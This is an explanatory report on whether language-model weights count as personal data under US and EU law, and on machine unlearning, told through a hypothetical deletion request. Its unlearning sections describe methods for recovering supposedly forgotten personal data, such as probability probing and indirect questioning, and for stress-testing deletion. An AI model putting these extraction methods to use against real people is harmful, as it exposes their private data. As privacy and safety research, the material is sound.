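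The change from weights to systems could make a large difference. A system includes the filters around a model as well as the model. If a filter reliably stops the chatbot from repeating Pruitt's diagnosis, the developer can argue that its system is no longer capable of outputting it and therefore holds nothing for her to delete, although the weights are the same as before. The legislature's own analysis gives this argument some support. Francis and colleagues report that it suggested four ways to comply with a deletion request:

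- filter what goes into and comes out of the system
- leave the person's information out of the training data
- train the model further so that it stops giving the information
- alter the weights directly

The result is close to what ICLE wants, a law that applies to outputs. But the analysis is not part of the statute, and CalPrivacy or the attorney general could read the bill more strictly. A developer that publishes its weights would also struggle to make this argument.

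AB 1008 probably doesn't protect the phone number on Pruitt's porch permit, because the CCPA doesn't count public records as personal information, whether they are on paper or inside a model. An early version of the bill would have stopped companies from treating scraped web pages as publicly available information, but Bauer-Kahan dropped that part after the industry groups raised First Amendment objections.

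### The sentence that Alabama dropped

The Alabama Legislature's *Commerce and Small Business Substitute to HB351* (2026), a February draft, defined an AI model as an algorithm together with its weights. It stated that a model "does not inherently contain personally identifiable information" unless someone has explicitly embedded it. The draft would also have exempted AI models from the state's new privacy law, but only if they contained no such data and nobody could extract any. That condition would have removed much of the exemption's value, because a developer whose model had memorised even one private phone number could not have relied on it.

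The legislature removed the exemption before passing the bill, according to the law firm Herzog's *Alabama Joins States Enacting Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2026). It also removed the definition. The governor signed the law on April 17, and it takes effect in May 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Alabama Enacts Comprehensive Consumer Data Privacy Law* (2026). Alabama therefore has no special rule for weights, and a court would have to apply the ordinary definition of personal data, which covers information "linked or reasonably linkable" to a person but not public records.

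The enacted text of the Alabama Legislature's *Alabama Personal Data Protection Act* (2026) might let developers avoid the question. It lets people have their data deleted no matter who collected it, but a company may decline a request if it can prove that the request is "technically infeasible". A developer that could not remove a diagnosis from its weights could rely on this clause without arguing about what weights contain.

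### Does a model store anything about Mia Müller?

The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Unlike the American state laws, it has no general exemption for public information, so the number on Pruitt's permit would be personal data if she lived in Hamburg.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, makes the best-known argument that trained weights are not personal information. It starts from the fact that a model reads text as tokens. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns how likely "ller" is to follow "Mü" in various contexts, but it does not store the name. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that person owns, but a fragment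 like "ller" does not point to anyone.

The paper also argues that extracting training data from a model takes expertise, money and usually a copy of the training set to check the results against. Under EU case law, information is not personal if identifying someone from it would take disproportionate effort. The paper concludes that people have rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but none over the model. A company could lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

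The argument about tokens would also imply that a text file can't contain personal information, because its characters identify nobody on their own. Their arrangement can identify Mia Müller, and so can weights that make a model complete her name with her correct phone number. The argument about effort is better, but it depends on the model and the person. GPT-J output Enron email addresses without any hint, but a private person's phone number would be far harder to extract.

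Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reach the opposite conclusion from Hamburg's. They point out that nobody can read a JPEG or an MP3 without software either, yet both can be personal data. If someone can extract personal data from a model by reasonable means, they argue, the model is itself personal data, and the rights to see, correct and erase that data extend to it. They suspect that regulators who disagree are worried about the practical consequences. One awkward consequence is that a university that downloaded an open model would be processing the personal data of everyone whose data the model had memorised, and would owe each of them legal duties.

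*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position in between. It argues that a model contains only the few personal details it has memorised, and that it takes the right prompt to retrieve them. Whether anyone is likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application. This position fits the evidence on memorisation best. A model might contain a chancellor's date of birth but nothing about Pruitt, in which case she would have nothing to erase from its weights.

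### The European test

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* after Ireland's regulator asked for a common position. The opinion rejects the view that a trained model is always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if the developer did not design the model to give it out.

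A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or get such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including future misuse if the model leaks. They may therefore judge a company's internal model less strictly than one that anybody can download. A model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks.

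The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning for every person. That standard is very hard for a frontier model to meet. If a chatbot with web search turned off gives a politician's correct date of birth, it has probably produced personal data from its training, and the GDPR covers that data even though it is public. For private people, the developer would have to prove that the model doesn't leak their data, and even a large test that finds no leaks can't rule them out.

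The GDPR applies to a model that fails the test. Failing doesn't make the model illegal, but the developer needs a legal basis for running it and may have to answer requests for erasure. If the developer also broke the law in training the model, regulators can fine the developer, suspend the processing, or order the erasure of part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model. They must weigh the harm to people against cost and feasibility, and may consider that the developer could retrain the model instead. A developer that can prove its model is anonymous avoids most of this, because the earlier breach then doesn't affect the model's later use.

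The opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts. Not all German regulators have followed Hamburg's reasoning. In July 2025 the federal regulator announced a public consultation on AI models and stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI (2025)).

### What copyright courts decided about weights

In November 2025, two courts considered the similar question of whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the model had never stored or reproduced them. Getty had argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have involved copying the photographs.

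A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics, and that this was copying even though the weights represented them only as probabilities.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. In the Munich case, the model reproduced lyrics almost word for word, and the court inferred from this output that the weights contained them, much as Nolte and colleagues reason from output to weights. The London judge found that the model in her case did not contain the photographs. Both are first-instance decisions, and neither was about privacy. Copyright protects the way a work expresses something, while privacy law also protects plain facts. A model that reported Pruitt's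 diagnosis in new wording would disclose personal data even though it copied nobody's text.

### Models that the FTC had deleted

American regulators have made companies destroy models without first deciding whether weights are personal information. FTC staff wrote in a blog post that earlier orders required companies to delete models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with unlawfully obtained data. These orders are meant to stop companies from profiting from a violation, so they don't depend on whether anyone could extract the data from the model.

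| Company | What the FTC alleged | What it had to delete besides data |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users of its photo app about face recognition | Face-recognition models built with users' photos |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Collected children's data without their parents' consent | Algorithms built with that data |
| Ring (2023) | Let staff watch customers' private videos and trained algorithms on them | Models and algorithms built with those videos |
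| Rite Aid (2023) | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Algorithms built with the shoppers' images |

These were all specialised products, not general-purpose language models. Everalbum had used millions of images of faces, a tiny dataset compared with a frontier model's training set. The FTC's post doesn't give the size of the deleted models or mention any check that they were gone. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, which creates a legal risk for a company that lies but involves no inspection.

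Using this remedy on a frontier developer would be harder. Scraping public web pages is not clearly unlawful in the United States, so the FTC would have an easier case against a developer that broke a promise to its own users, for example by training on the chats of people who had opted out. The staff post warns AI companies against breaking such promises. Even if those chats were a millionth of the training data, the model would still have been developed "in part" with them. Destroying the model would be a very severe penalty for the breach, and a court might well refuse to approve it.

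### Privacy cases against frontier developers

In the most prominent case, Italy's regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and later fined OpenAI €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the regulator had found OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis. The decision also required OpenAI to run a media campaign about how it trains its models, but did not require it to delete a model.

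The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled all of it a year later. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), the court ruled only that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the regulator of the country where a company has its main EU office normally takes the lead, and OpenAI's is in Ireland. The ruling therefore makes it harder for regulators in other EU countries to act on their own.

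Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count seems to omit Italy's €5 million fine against Luka in 2025, though Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, is not a frontier developer.

Other European decisions have concerned the use of data or access to a service. In January 2025 Italy ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had already published its model's weights, so an order to delete them could not have removed the copies other people had downloaded. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, provisionally finding that Meta had a legal basis.

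The Munich ruling therefore came closest to covering a frontier model's weights. The court largely granted GEMA's request for an injunction and treated the lyrics in the weights as an infringement separate from the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. But the injunction protects songwriters, and someone in Pruitt's position would need a privacy court or regulator to treat personal information in the weights the same way.

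### The GDPR as an alternative to broker rules

Much of the difficulty in applying California's broker law to developers comes from the law's definitions. The GDPR avoids most of that difficulty because it covers anyone who decides why and how to process personal data.

| Question | California | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to sell the data? | Yes, under the Delete Act | No |
| Are public records exempt? | Yes | No |
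| Does a developer need a legal basis before training? | Generally not | Yes |
| Can a model hold personal information? | An AI system can, if it is capable of outputting it | Yes, unless the chance of getting it out is insignificant |
| Can one request reach hundreds of companies? | Yes, if they are registered brokers | No |

Developers usually can't ask everyone on the web for consent, so they will most likely claim "legitimate interests" as their legal basis. The EDPB sets out three steps for this. The developer must identify a real and lawful interest, such as building a chatbot. It must show that it could not achieve this in a less intrusive way. People's own interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's, which depends partly on whether people could have expected this use of their data. Someone like Pruitt also has a right to object.

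In principle, these rules would help her more than California's do. She could challenge the training itself, even though the county had published her number. But she would have to approach each developer separately, and the Italian case shows that a regulator can spend a long time on a case without success.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would ease the rules for developers. It would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, as long as people can object and their rights do not outweigh those interests. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for a company with no realistic means of identifying the person. The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on it.

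Another part of the proposal deals with sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in a model by accident. A developer that found Pruitt's diagnosis in its training set or its model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could leave the diagnosis in place but would have to keep it out of the model's answers. The Commission therefore accepts in its draft that weights can hold personal data and that a developer may not be able to remove it.

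## Can one person's data be removed from trained weights?

A developer can be certain of removing someone's data from a model only by retraining the model from scratch without it, which costs far too much to do for each request. Faster methods, called unlearning, change the existing weights instead. Unlearning can often stop a model from answering direct questions about the data. But in tests on small open models, researchers could often recover the supposedly removed information, and carrying out many removal requests in a row damaged the models' other abilities.

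### What would count as removal?

Suppose Dolores Pruitt asks a developer to remove her phone number from its model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give a strict definition of success. Call the full training data D and the part to be forgotten F. Unlearning is exact if, for any choice of D and F,

distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D − F)

The left side describes the models that unlearning could produce, and the right side describes the models that training without F could have produced. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data end with different weights, so no single set of weights is the correct target.

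Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, so most researchers accept an approximate version:

distance between the two distributions ≤ τ

Here τ is the tolerance. A common measure of the distance uses two small numbers, ε and δ. The probability of any outcome after unlearning must be at most e^ε times its probability after retraining, plus δ, and the same must hold in reverse. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome could be more than about 10.5% more likely than after retraining. If a retrained model had a one-in-ten-million chance of guessing Pruitt's number, the unlearned model's chance would be at most about 1.1 in ten million.

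Even exact unlearning might leave her number in the model, though. If the number also appears on a page that stays in the training data, a retrained model could still learn it, and so could a correctly unlearned one. The developer therefore has to find the porch permit, the people-search page and the neighbour's chat before it removes anything. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes requests to forget a text from requests to forget a person or other subject. Researchers usually handle a request about a person by collecting texts about them and unlearning those, so the model keeps whatever it learned from the texts they missed.

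### Why a phone number has no address in the weights

A model has no database row for Pruitt's number, and there is no index of which weights changed when the model trained on it, or by how much.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that matter most to a given text by switching off one layer at a time and measuring how much the model's predictions of the text changed. The most important layers differed from one removal request to the next, and changing the most important quarter of them gave the best balance between forgetting the text and keeping other abilities. On Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights in 32 layers, that means adjusting eight layers, or well over a billion weights, for a single request. The model also uses those weights for other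 tasks, so changing them risks side effects.

### Retraining, in whole or in part

A developer can avoid having to find the right weights by deleting Pruitt's pages from the training set and retraining the model from scratch. The new model satisfies the definition automatically. But training Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, took about 1.7 million A100 chip-hours, or about a week on 10,000 chips, according to *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024). Retraining it every 45 days, as often as California's brokers must collect deletion requests, would take nearly 14 million chip-hours a year.

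Developers train new models anyway, so leaving Pruitt's pages out of the next one would cost little extra. But she would have to wait for that model, and her number would stay in the old one until the developer withdrew it.

An approach that takes less computation is to plan for deletion before training. In SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, the developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts called shards and trains a separate model on each. The 20 models produce answers jointly, for example by voting. When Pruitt's request arrives, the developer finds the shard that contains her permit, deletes the permit and retrains only that shard's model, because the other 19 were not trained on it. *MobText-SISA* (2025) describes how to reduce retraining further by dividing each shard into slices and saving copies of the model along the way. Retraining can then start from the last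 copy made before the permit was added.

Retraining only the shard that contains a person's data works well for small models. In *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026), training a 20-shard detector took 326 seconds, while retraining one shard generally took about six. Smaller shards are faster to retrain, but each model learns from less data. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports this tradeoff on SST-2, a test of whether a model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Going from 5 shards to 200 cut retraining time from 0.19 seconds to 0.0035 seconds and lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 78.6%.

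The savings disappear as requests accumulate. With 20 equal shards, a randomly placed request misses any given shard 95% of the time. The chance that 100 requests all miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, 100 requests therefore touch

20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) ≈ 19.9 shards

so the developer has to retrain almost everything. Even ten requests would touch about eight shards. If the developer used 1,000 shards, 100 requests would touch only about 95 of them, but each model would learn from a thousandth of the text, and a language model trained on so little would be much worse. The 600,000 people who have used DROP would almost certainly reach all 1,000 shards anyway. Researchers have tried dividing the data more cleverly, but *SoK* (2026) concludes that the basic trade-off remains.

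*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls this approach rarely practical for modern language models because it needs special training pipelines and much more storage. Qiu and colleagues add that it cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. It is more promising for a company that further trains a finished model on its customers' files. The company can put what the model learns from each shard into a small add-on module, and retrain only that module when a customer asks for deletion. Exact methods for whole language models are still at the research stage. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes one for models with billions of weights.

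### Pushing the model away from the data

Most methods for removing data from language models start from the finished weights and run training in reverse. The simplest, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the actual next word or digit, whereas ordinary training raises it. The developer gives the model the text up to the first digit of Pruitt's number, adjusts the weights to make that digit less probable, and repeats the process for each remaining digit.

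Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, explain what goes wrong. Nothing in gradient ascent tells it when to stop, so it can keep pushing the probability down until the model gets worse at everything. Developers therefore usually add a second goal and minimise

forgetting loss + λ × retention loss

The first term is high while the model still reproduces the unwanted text. The second term rises as the model's behaviour on other text gets worse, and λ sets its weight.

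Another method, negative preference optimization (NPO), weakens the push as the text becomes less likely than it was in the original model. With the parameter β set to 1, the push starts as strong as in gradient ascent and falls to about 2% of that strength once the text is 100 times less likely.

Di Gennaro and colleagues' own method compares each unwanted word or digit with the model's most likely alternatives, and stops once few of the unwanted ones still dominate. This gives a mathematical limit on verbatim recall. If each of the seven digits after Pruitt's area code had a probability of 90% before unlearning, the model would produce the whole number 48% of the time. If unlearning held each digit to at most 50%, that would fall to at most 0.8% (0.5⁷), which could still be about 78,000 times the chance that a model with no information about her would guess right. The researchers also found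 that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family unlearned the data about as well as smaller ones and kept more of their other abilities. That is encouraging for frontier developers, but the tests used invented biographies, news articles and books, rather than facts scattered across a web-sized training set.

Stronger guarantees exist for simpler models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes an early method that could certify removal, but only for linear and logistic regression, two basic statistical techniques. The paper's own method made an image classifier forget a random tenth of its training pictures so well that strong tests could not tell which ones it had forgotten. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) proves that its method is about as accurate as possible for models fitted by least squares, with an error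 that depends partly on the share of data forgotten. But the proof assumes that the model has far fewer parameters than there are records to forget. Pruitt's request involves the opposite, a handful of records and a model with billions of parameters.

A theoretical result also casts doubt on gradient ascent. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves that gradient ascent drives two simple linear models apart exponentially fast if they were trained on the same data in different orders. After enough steps, they cannot both match the model that retraining would produce. If language models behave similarly, a developer that ignores the order of its training data has no general way to know what model unlearning should produce.

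### Editing a fact directly

A developer could instead try to change what the model associates with Pruitt's name, rather than making her number less likely. Editing methods look for the weights that link a subject to a fact and adjust them so that the model gives a different answer. This suits corrections, such as a new head of state, better than deletions, because only a correction comes with a right answer to put in. If the developer replaced Pruitt's number with a made-up one, the new number might belong to a stranger.

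Editing also assumes that the fact sits in a small part of the model. Xu and colleagues argue that narrow edits leave traces of the fact elsewhere in the model. One such method, PISCES, ruined the model when they applied it to a long series of requests.

### How researchers got the data back

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to Pruitt's request. The researchers invented 400 people with birth years, blood types, Canadian postcodes and social insurance numbers. They trained two open models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, until both could repeat every detail, then applied five unlearning methods to selected details.

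Gradient ascent with a retention term left postcodes recoverable from the model's probabilities, even though the model's answers were nonsense and the method seemed to have worked perfectly. Choosing the least likely character at each position, from only the letters or digits that can appear in a postcode, recovered about 97% of the characters. Unlearning had made the correct characters so improbable that they stood out. A model that had never seen Pruitt's number would give each digit roughly a 10% chance, so a digit with almost no chance is also a clue to the real number.

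The postcode test covered only five people, so the 97% figure is rough. But the same method worked on the other details and on the second model, and it revealed nothing from a comparison model that had not been trained on the data.

Teaching the model to say "I don't know" was just as easy to undo. This method scored 82% on forgetting birth years, but the score fell to 3% when the researchers made the model choose among plausible years. NPO was harder to undo, though a search through the model's most likely postcodes still came closer to the right ones than random guesses did.

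The researchers needed the model's probabilities for individual characters, which chatbot users do not normally see. A method that fails this test could still keep Pruitt's number from a stranger using a chatbot, but it would protect her much less if the developer had published the weights.

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tested whether a model had forgotten a person by asking about him without using his name. Maharjan and Liu applied three methods to make Qwen3-8B forget Elon Musk, then gave it a fact about an unnamed subject and asked it to choose another fact about the same subject. One question described the Hyperloop, and the right answer mentioned Neuralink. The model still got 58% to 69% of these questions right, and in about nine cases out of ten it wrote Musk's name in its reasoning. Llama-3-8B forgot more, but its accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell from 100% to between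 37% and 52%.

With less famous subjects, the unlearned Qwen model never wrote the name but still matched 60% to 90% of the facts. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple choice and the researchers used only ones the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Even the least famous subjects had substantial Wikipedia pages, so the results may not apply well to someone like Pruitt. The test does show that searching a chatbot's answers for a person's name can miss what the model still associates with them.

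### What happens after hundreds of requests?

A frontier developer would receive deletion requests continually, but most experiments remove all the requested data at once. Xu and colleagues created 600 synthetic items of personal, copyrighted and harmful text, trained several models on them, then made up to 300 deletion requests one after another. They compared the results with a reference model trained only on the remaining items. A score of 1 in the first two columns means a perfect match with that reference.

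| Method, on Llama-3-8B after 300 requests | Match on forgotten items | Match on kept items | General knowledge test | School maths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent with training on kept items | 0.55 | 0.48 | 62.2% | 47.1% |
| NPO with a retention term | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2% | 53.0% |
| PISCES (editing) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 25.6% | 0% |
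| FIT (the researchers' method) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

Gradient ascent had already reduced both matches to zero after 60 requests. Its final score on the general knowledge test, which has four options per question, was about what random guessing would get. FIT skips repetitive parts of requests, chooses a gentler or harsher method for each request, and changes only the most relevant layers. It preserved the model's general abilities well but matched the reference model only partly, even on items it was supposed to keep. On the larger Qwen3-14B, its match on forgotten items rose to 0.89, but the model's maths score was about ten points below the reference model's.

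This is progress, since earlier studies typically tested fewer than ten requests. But DROP has had about 2,000 times as many users as the experiment had requests.

### Can forgotten data come back?

Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In 4-bit compression, each weight can take only 16 values. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and compression rounds both values to 0.5, the change is lost. *KUDA* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which this kind of rounding brought back supposedly deleted knowledge.

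The risk from compression depends on the unlearning method and the data. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that 4-bit compression worsened the results of most standard methods on Llama-2-7B. Compression appeared not to affect gradient ascent, but only because that method had already made the model useless. The method in *KUDA* still worked under both 8-bit and 4-bit compression, with some loss of quality. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reduced the return of forgotten text in a 7-billion-weight model by changing only about 0.1% of the weights. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little of their invented personal details. Better methods may therefore be able to solve the compression problem.

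Further training is harder to guard against, because developers keep updating their models. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which small amounts of extra training revealed information that a model had seemingly forgotten. This can happen even when the later training doesn't include the deleted data. When Xu and colleagues trained the model further on a mixture of kept and unrelated text, FIT resisted this better than most methods. It also held up reasonably well when they used either kind of text alone. A developer would still have to test for Pruitt's number after each update.

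### Why silence is not proof

The simplest check is to ask the model for Pruitt's number. If it declines, the number could still be in the weights, because the model may have declined because of a filter, because it has learned to refuse, or because the question was badly worded. Yoon and colleagues point out that many common tests give better scores to models whose answers overlap less with the deleted text, so a model that refuses every question gets the best possible score. A model properly retrained without that text might still answer partly correctly from other sources, and would then score worse.

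A better test compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the data. TOFU, a widely used set of questions about fictitious authors, was designed for this purpose, but Yoon and colleagues found that several later studies skipped the comparison and only counted wrong answers. Training a comparison model for each request is too expensive at frontier scale. The researchers suggest substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before training on the disputed data.

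For a phone number, an auditor with access to the model's probabilities could run a simpler test. She could mix Pruitt's real number with 9,999 invented ones in the same format and rank them all by the probability the model assigns them. The real number would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking if the model had learned nothing about it. First place would suggest that the model still retains the number, and last place would suggest that unlearning had lowered its probability too far. The auditor would need to repeat the test with different wordings and for many people, since one number can land near the middle by luck. The developer would also have to keep a record of the deleted numbers or ask people for them again.

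Even a good result would apply only to the version tested. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied 20 measures of forgetting to 150 unlearned models, and found that many models' scores on some common measures dropped after compression. An auditor should test the version that customers use. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, warn that information can survive outside the weights, in search indexes, caches and a chatbot's stored memories, and return from there. They would accept a claim of removal only if tests covered all these places, included attempts to recover the information, and continued after later updates.

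Retraining is much easier to verify, because the evidence is in the developer's files and an auditor doesn't need to interpret the weights. She can check that Pruitt's pages were missing from the training set and that the developer trained the new model from scratch on that set.

### Is "unlearning" the right word?

Yoon and colleagues mainly object that researchers use "unlearning" for almost anything that stops a model from giving an answer. They want to reserve the term for removing the influence of specified training data, judged by comparison with a model retrained without that data, and to call other methods suppression, editing or refusal.

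The distinction matters most when a model has learned a skill from the data. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked maths solutions without permission. If the model later refuses to repeat those solutions but still solves similar problems better than it did before training on them, it has kept most of the benefit. Retraining the model without the solutions would remove whatever skill came from them. Deliberately corrupted training data poses a similar problem, because it can change a model's behaviour even if the model never repeats it.

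One objection is that people asking for privacy mostly want the model to stop disclosing their data. Yoon and colleagues accept that this is often enough, and it probably is for Pruitt, as long as determined questioning can't get the model to reveal her number. They also consider it a reasonable compromise to keep the broad term "unlearning" with qualifiers, as in "data unlearning", if each qualified term comes with a clear guarantee. The wording would matter in a regulator's report because, if a developer could mark a request as "deleted" after training its model to refuse, Pruitt would have no way of knowing that her number was still recoverable.

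### People who choose their requests strategically

Researchers usually test unlearning by deleting random records, but real people decide when to request deletion, and sometimes they do it together. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) studies both adaptive and collective requests. People make adaptive requests in reaction to how the model changes after other people's deletions. Collective requests are coordinated, as when an authors' guild votes to withdraw all its members' novels.

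People can have good reasons to be adaptive. Suppose a developer accepts deletion requests for a month before publishing a model's weights. Pruitt tries the chatbot, doesn't get her number, and decides not to request deletion. The developer then processes everyone else's requests, and the published model gives her number. This could happen because deleting some records can expose others. Cianfarani and Cohen cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who removed the records most vulnerable to a privacy attack and found that other records became more vulnerable.

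Strategic deletion requests can also weaken sharding, because its guarantee assumes that requests don't depend on how the developer split the data. Someone who studies the models' answers may learn something about the split and use it to choose which data to delete. The remaining models may then differ from those that retraining from scratch would produce. Earlier researchers showed that the guarantee fails in this situation and repaired it by adding carefully measured randomness.

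Cianfarani and Cohen mainly consider the worst case, in which people requesting deletion want to do as much damage as possible. They prove that requesters can do more harm by coordinating than by acting independently, and more by adapting their choices than by fixing them in advance. In tests on image classifiers, requesters who targeted the most valuable training examples did clearly more damage than random deletion. They didn't test language models, where any one person's data is a tiny part of the whole, so a few thousand hostile requests might do little harm through retraining alone. The damage from repeated gradient ascent is a more immediate concern. A data broker can delete 10,000 rows without this problem, whatever the requesters' motives.

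### Which duties could a developer meet today?

Cianfarani and Cohen write that unlearning methods are not yet suitable for large-scale deployment. Evidence from small models supports their judgement, but the judgement applies to some duties much more than others.

| Duty | Could a frontier developer meet it now? |
|---|---|
| Delete Pruitt's number from training sets and chat logs | Yes, wherever a search finds it |
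| Leave it out of the next model | Yes, if the search finds every copy |
| Make the current model less likely to recite it | Probably, with some risk to other abilities |
| Make the current model equivalent to one that never saw it | Only by retraining |
| Remove everything the current model learned about her | Only by retraining without every text about her |
| Change the weights for hundreds of thousands of people in turn | No reliable method |
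| Prove the removal | Yes after retraining, from records; otherwise only in part |

If a law gave developers 45 days to remove a person's data from a model, and defined removal as Yoon and colleagues do, developers would in practice have to retrain the model or withdraw it. Requiring them to leave the data out of the next model would be far cheaper, and an auditor could check that they had done so. But Pruitt's number would stay in the current weights for months, and the developer would have to search each new training set for it, since a crawler might collect the same page again.

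Neither duty would cover copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded. Those people have access to the model's probabilities, which Hu and colleagues needed for their recovery tests.

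## What can developers do instead of deleting from the weights?

A developer can stop its chatbot from giving out most phone numbers on request, and keep them out of the next model, without changing a trained model's weights. These measures matter because there is still no robust, verifiable way to make a model unlearn data, as Kang, Bui and colleagues concluded in *Unlearning Imperative* (2025). A developer could use them to carry out much of a DROP-style request within 45 days, but they would not change the model in service or any weights that other people had downloaded.

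### Screening text before training

The most direct substitute is to remove personal details from the text before a model trains on it. Software can search for patterns, such as ten digits formatted like a phone number, and replace each match with a placeholder, leaving the rest of the page intact. A model could still use Dolores Pruitt's porch permit to learn what a building permit looks like.

Filters miss some personal data. A filter that caught 99% of the roughly 278,000 phone numbers that Subramani and colleagues estimated were in the Pile would leave nearly 2,800. A stricter filter would also remove part numbers and the phone numbers of shops. Pattern matching also can't detect a neighbour's remark that Pruitt has cancer. A language model could look for remarks like that, but running one over trillions of words takes far more computing than matching patterns, and it would have to keep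 newspaper reports about a president's health.

Google filtered "certain personal information" out of the training data for its Gemma 2 models, according to the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). The ordinary Gemma models still memorised detectable amounts of their training text, though the test counted text of any kind, not just personal details.

### Removing some people's data can expose others

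Removing only the people who ask from the training data can lead a model to reveal other people's information. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text, each address once, and trained GPT-2 XL further on that text. They prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text and noted which of the addresses it produced. Then they deleted those addresses from the training text and repeated the training from the original model. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first one had not. It took four rounds before the same prompts produced no more addresses.

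Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Training is partly random, so to check whether that explained the result, the researchers retrained five models without deleting anything. These exposed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion. Most of the newly exposed addresses were already fairly predictable for the first model.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already found this effect in image classifiers. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), they reported that removing the most exposed examples improved privacy only twofold, instead of the expected 15-fold, because of this effect.

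A developer that screens out all private phone numbers protects people much better than one that waits for requests. When Borkar and colleagues trained one model on all the email addresses in their data and another on half of them, the first gave out 283 and the second 57. Adding other people's addresses also made existing ones up to about 7.5 times easier to extract. If Pruitt's neighbours had their numbers removed and she didn't, the next model might be more likely to give out hers. These experiments used fairly small models and text full of email addresses, so the effect in a frontier model could be much weaker.

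### Removing duplicates

Models tend to memorise repeated text, so developers look for duplicates in the training data and keep one copy. ICLE reports that this can cut verbatim memorisation by about a factor of ten. In its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, Anthropic lists removing duplicates among the steps it may take before training.

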